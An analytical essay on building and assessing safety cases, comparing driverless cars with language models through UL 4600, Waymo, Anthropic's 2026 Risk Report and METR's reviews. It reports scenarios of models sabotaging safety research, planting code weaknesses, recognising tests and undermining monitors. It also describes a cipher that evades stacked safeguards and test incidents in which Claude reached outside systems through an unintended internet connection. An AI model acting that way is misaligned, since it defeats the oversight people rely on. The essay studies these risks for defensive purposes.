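Suppose a company wants to run driverless cars in a city where it snows on one drive in 10,000. It has tested the cars thoroughly in dry weather but hardly at all in snow. It forbids driving in snow and adds a detector that makes the car stop safely when it snows. Tests show that the detector misses snow one time in 100, so undetected snow affects one drive in a million. Even if all those drives ended in a crash, snow would add no more than one crash per million drives to the rate in dry weather. The company can calculate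 this limit without knowing how well the cars drive in snow, but it needs weather records, a test of the detector and evidence that stopping is safe.

UL 4600, a voluntary standard that the American organisation UL first published in 2020, applies this approach to vehicles that drive without human supervision. The developer has to present a safety case and have an independent assessor check it. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes, and the developer has to deal with each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It sets no minimum mileage or pass mark for the vehicle's driving.

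This flexibility has advantages over a fixed list of tests. The National Research Council warned that when a standard prescribes the process, software producers may follow it and claim dependability without any direct evidence about the product. But a flexible standard relies more on the assessor's judgement. A developer can write a persuasive argument that omits a serious hazard, and the assessor has to notice.

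UL 4600 also requires the developer to choose measurements that would reveal when part of the argument has become false. The National Research Council gives the example of a factory protection system designed to fail at most once in 1,000 uses. Its engineers assume that the factory will need it no more than ten times a year, so it should fail at most once a century. If the factory turns out to need it 200 times a year, the system could fail every five years, even though it works as well as the tests showed. The council recommends taking the system out of service until someone has re-examined the case or found more evidence.

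Waymo published its approach to supporting a safety claim in 2023. The main claim is that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. Waymo separately considers hazards from the vehicle's design, from its behaviour in traffic and from running the service. It combines hazard analysis with simulations, track tests and public driving, and senior staff review the evidence before a new release. Waymo then compares the cars' record on the road with its predictions.

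Waymo's crash record now supports this argument much more strongly than simulations alone could, but it covers only part of what the safety case has to establish. Waymo needs a separate measurement to claim that its cars rarely do things like entering a closed freeway.

### When the evidence shares an assumption

Several pieces of evidence support a claim more strongly than any one of them only if they don't all depend on the same thing. In the snow example, the detector might use the same camera as the driving software. If snow covers the lens on half of all snowy drives, it blinds both, and undetected snow affects at least 50 drives in a million instead of one. Testing the detector with a clean lens would not reveal the problem.

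Safeguards around a language model can also fail on the same inputs. Suppose the model's training, a filter and a monitor each miss one dangerous request in 100. If their mistakes were independent, one dangerous request in a million would get past all three. But if one in 1,000 uses a cipher that none of them can decode, at least one in 1,000 gets through. Adding a fourth safeguard that can't decode the cipher wouldn't bring the rate below that.

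Anthropic's hacking incidents involved a shared assumption of this sort. The testers believed the test environment had no internet access, so they told Claude it was in a simulation. They also ran it without the released models' cyber safeguards, as is usual in such tests. Both decisions were reasonable if the environment was isolated, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner.

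Sometimes a safety argument relies on a safeguard that isn't working. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. A safety case written during those months could have cited good test results for the classifiers and still have overstated the protection they gave in use.

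Tests and monitoring can share an oracle as well. If the same model grades the test answers and monitors for problems after release, any kind of harm it fails to detect will be missing from both records. The records will then agree, and the developer may take this as confirmation.

### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed safety arguments for language models so far. One part concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic considers models that have access to an organisation's systems and could, for instance, alter the results of safety research or leave weaknesses in code for later models to exploit. It concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low as of July 2026, up from its previous rating of "very low".

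The argument has eight main claims, and several depend on the first, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic uses this term for the ability to deliberately undermine the methods people use to evaluate and restrain models. If models lack that ability, a misaligned model would probably have left signs, so finding none is evidence that the models are safe. That evidence is much weaker if models have the ability.

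How much a clean test result should reassure an assessor depends on how often the test would expose a misaligned model. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, then runs a test that never raises false alarms. If the test would expose a misaligned model 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to about 1%. If it would expose one only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 8%.

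Anthropic distinguishes misalignment that would show up across many situations from misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. It lists the second kind, which resembles the hidden trigger in the earlier arguments about testing, among the main limitations of its analysis. It also acknowledges that its models might recognise tests more often than it believes, and that abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as it trains larger models.

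The argument also relies on monitoring. Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, that some would probably happen where the company monitors, that a monitor would probably catch at least one, and that staff would probably then prevent the harm. Anthropic does not multiply these judgements together, but all four steps must hold for the argument to work, so it can be unlikely to hold even when each step is likely. If each step has a 90% chance given the ones before it, all four hold 66% of the time. At 80% each, they all hold 41% of the time.

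### METR's review

METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk assessment for Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was very low but not negligible (METR, 2026). It mainly disagreed about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were, because the model might have recognised that it was being tested and the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That record is useful evidence against frequent, visible harm, but weaker evidence against harm that a model would cause only when a rare opportunity arose.

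In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

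A reader can consistently agree with the conclusion while rejecting much of the argument. Someone may be right that a bridge will hold today's traffic without having shown that it would hold twice as much. Anthropic's models keep becoming more capable, and a conclusion that rests on limited ability has to be established again for each more capable model. On hacking tasks, models went within a year from completing the easier network in three of ten attempts to completing a much harder one every time.

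Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the company's evidence without running new tests. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact passages, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text.

METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the risk that AI models speed up AI research so much that people lose control of it. For this review, METR had extensive access to non-public data. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is hard to judge partly because the best tests of research tasks have become too easy. Once a model passes nearly all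 of them, they can no longer be used to establish an upper limit on what it can do.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains more broadly that AI companies generally don't make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could verify or falsify, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Anthropic's eight numbered claims are a step towards the structure Cotra wants. But most use words such as "unlikely" and "low", so it is hard to say what observation would prove them wrong.

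### What regulators ask developers to show

In 2025, a United Nations working party was developing a common method for assessing automated driving systems. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe its five parts: simulation, tests on a track, tests on public roads, an audit of the manufacturer's procedures, and monitoring in service. The manufacturer submits a safety case to the approval authority, which decides whether the vehicle may go on the road.

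The manufacturer's argument depends on the requirement. An existing UN regulation on automated lane keeping sets specific following distances, so the manufacturer can list the relevant tests and mark each as a pass or fail. The regulation also requires that the system cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. To show this, the manufacturer has to establish which collisions are foreseeable, which of those a good driver could prevent, and that the tests cover enough of them. The working party had not supplied methods or tools for doing this.

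The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers who sign it a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and covers risks such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. Developers have to evaluate their models for these risks, account for what users could get the models to do with effort, and in most cases bring in independent evaluators. They then report to the AI Office why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold.

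| | UN method for automated driving | EU code for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer has to show | The vehicle meets each requirement and avoids foreseeable, preventable collisions | Severe risks are acceptable under criteria the developer set in advance |
| Benchmark | A competent and careful human driver | None that applies to all developers |
| Main tests | Simulation, track and road | Evaluations of abilities, tendencies and safeguards |
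| Before release | An authority has to approve the vehicle | The developer submits a report but needs no approval |
| After release | Monitoring and reporting | Monitoring and reports of serious incidents |

The difference in benchmarks matters most. A carmaker and an authority can disagree about how good a careful driver is, but they can measure one. Nobody has a comparable reference for a model that might help someone make a weapon, so the code leaves developers to set their own limits. But the code also usefully requires developers to state when their reasoning would no longer hold, and car regulators could adopt the same requirement.

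### What a proof can cover

A formal proof is a mathematical argument that a property holds for every input, written in enough detail for a program to check each step. It can cover infinitely many inputs because its steps can apply to whole sets of them at once.

Suppose one neuron in a network computes 2a − b + 1, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The smallest possible result is 0.8 − 0.3 + 1 = 1.5, and the largest is 1.2 − 0.1 + 1 = 2.1. These two calculations cover every combination of a and b in those ranges. A program can calculate such ranges layer by layer and prove that no small change to a particular picture alters the network's answer.

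The ranges grow too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, a program that treats each term separately computes a range of −1 to 1 for x − x, although the answer is always 0. These errors accumulate over many layers until the final range is too wide to prove anything. More careful methods avoid some of this error but need far more computation, so complete proofs have mostly been limited to networks much smaller than a modern language model.

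Conventional software is easier to prove correct. In 2009, a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as specified. The program had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took many years of work. The team had to assume that the hardware and some parts of the software worked correctly.

For a car, engineers could prove a claim about braking. The car in the earlier cut-in example, closing on another at v metres per second, needs a gap of

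v/2 + v²/16

metres. This holds for every speed, so a proof that the software always keeps such a gap would cover all the cases between the points of a test grid. But the formula assumes a dry road. On a wet one, the car could crash while keeping exactly the gap that the proof guarantees, and the proof would contain no mistake.

The National Research Council separates two arguments. The first is that the software meets its specification, and a computer can in principle check this whole argument. The second is that meeting the specification produces the result people want in the physical world. This depends on facts about roads, machines and people, which experts have to confirm by other means.

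An accident in Warsaw in 1993 shows what can happen when this second argument fails. The software of an Airbus A320 blocked reverse thrust unless the landing gear on both sides was compressed, which was supposed to indicate that the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft landed in heavy wind and slid on water for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available. It ran off the runway and hit an embankment, killing a pilot. The software had met its specification, so neither a proof that it did nor more tests against the same specification would have revealed the problem.

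For language models, even the specification is hard to write. Nobody can define "gives no harmful medical advice" precisely enough for a proof, since whether advice is harmful depends on medicine, on the patient and on what the patient will do with it. Engineers can more easily prove properties of the ordinary software around the model. They might prove that an assistant cannot send an email until its user has clicked a button, whatever text the model produces. Such a proof doesn't require understanding the model, and a prompt injection can't bypass the click requirement.

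It still assumes that the user reads the email before clicking, and that the model has no other way to send it. The second assumption depends on how the system is installed. When Claude reached other organisations' systems during its hacking tests, it did so through an internet connection that wasn't supposed to be there.
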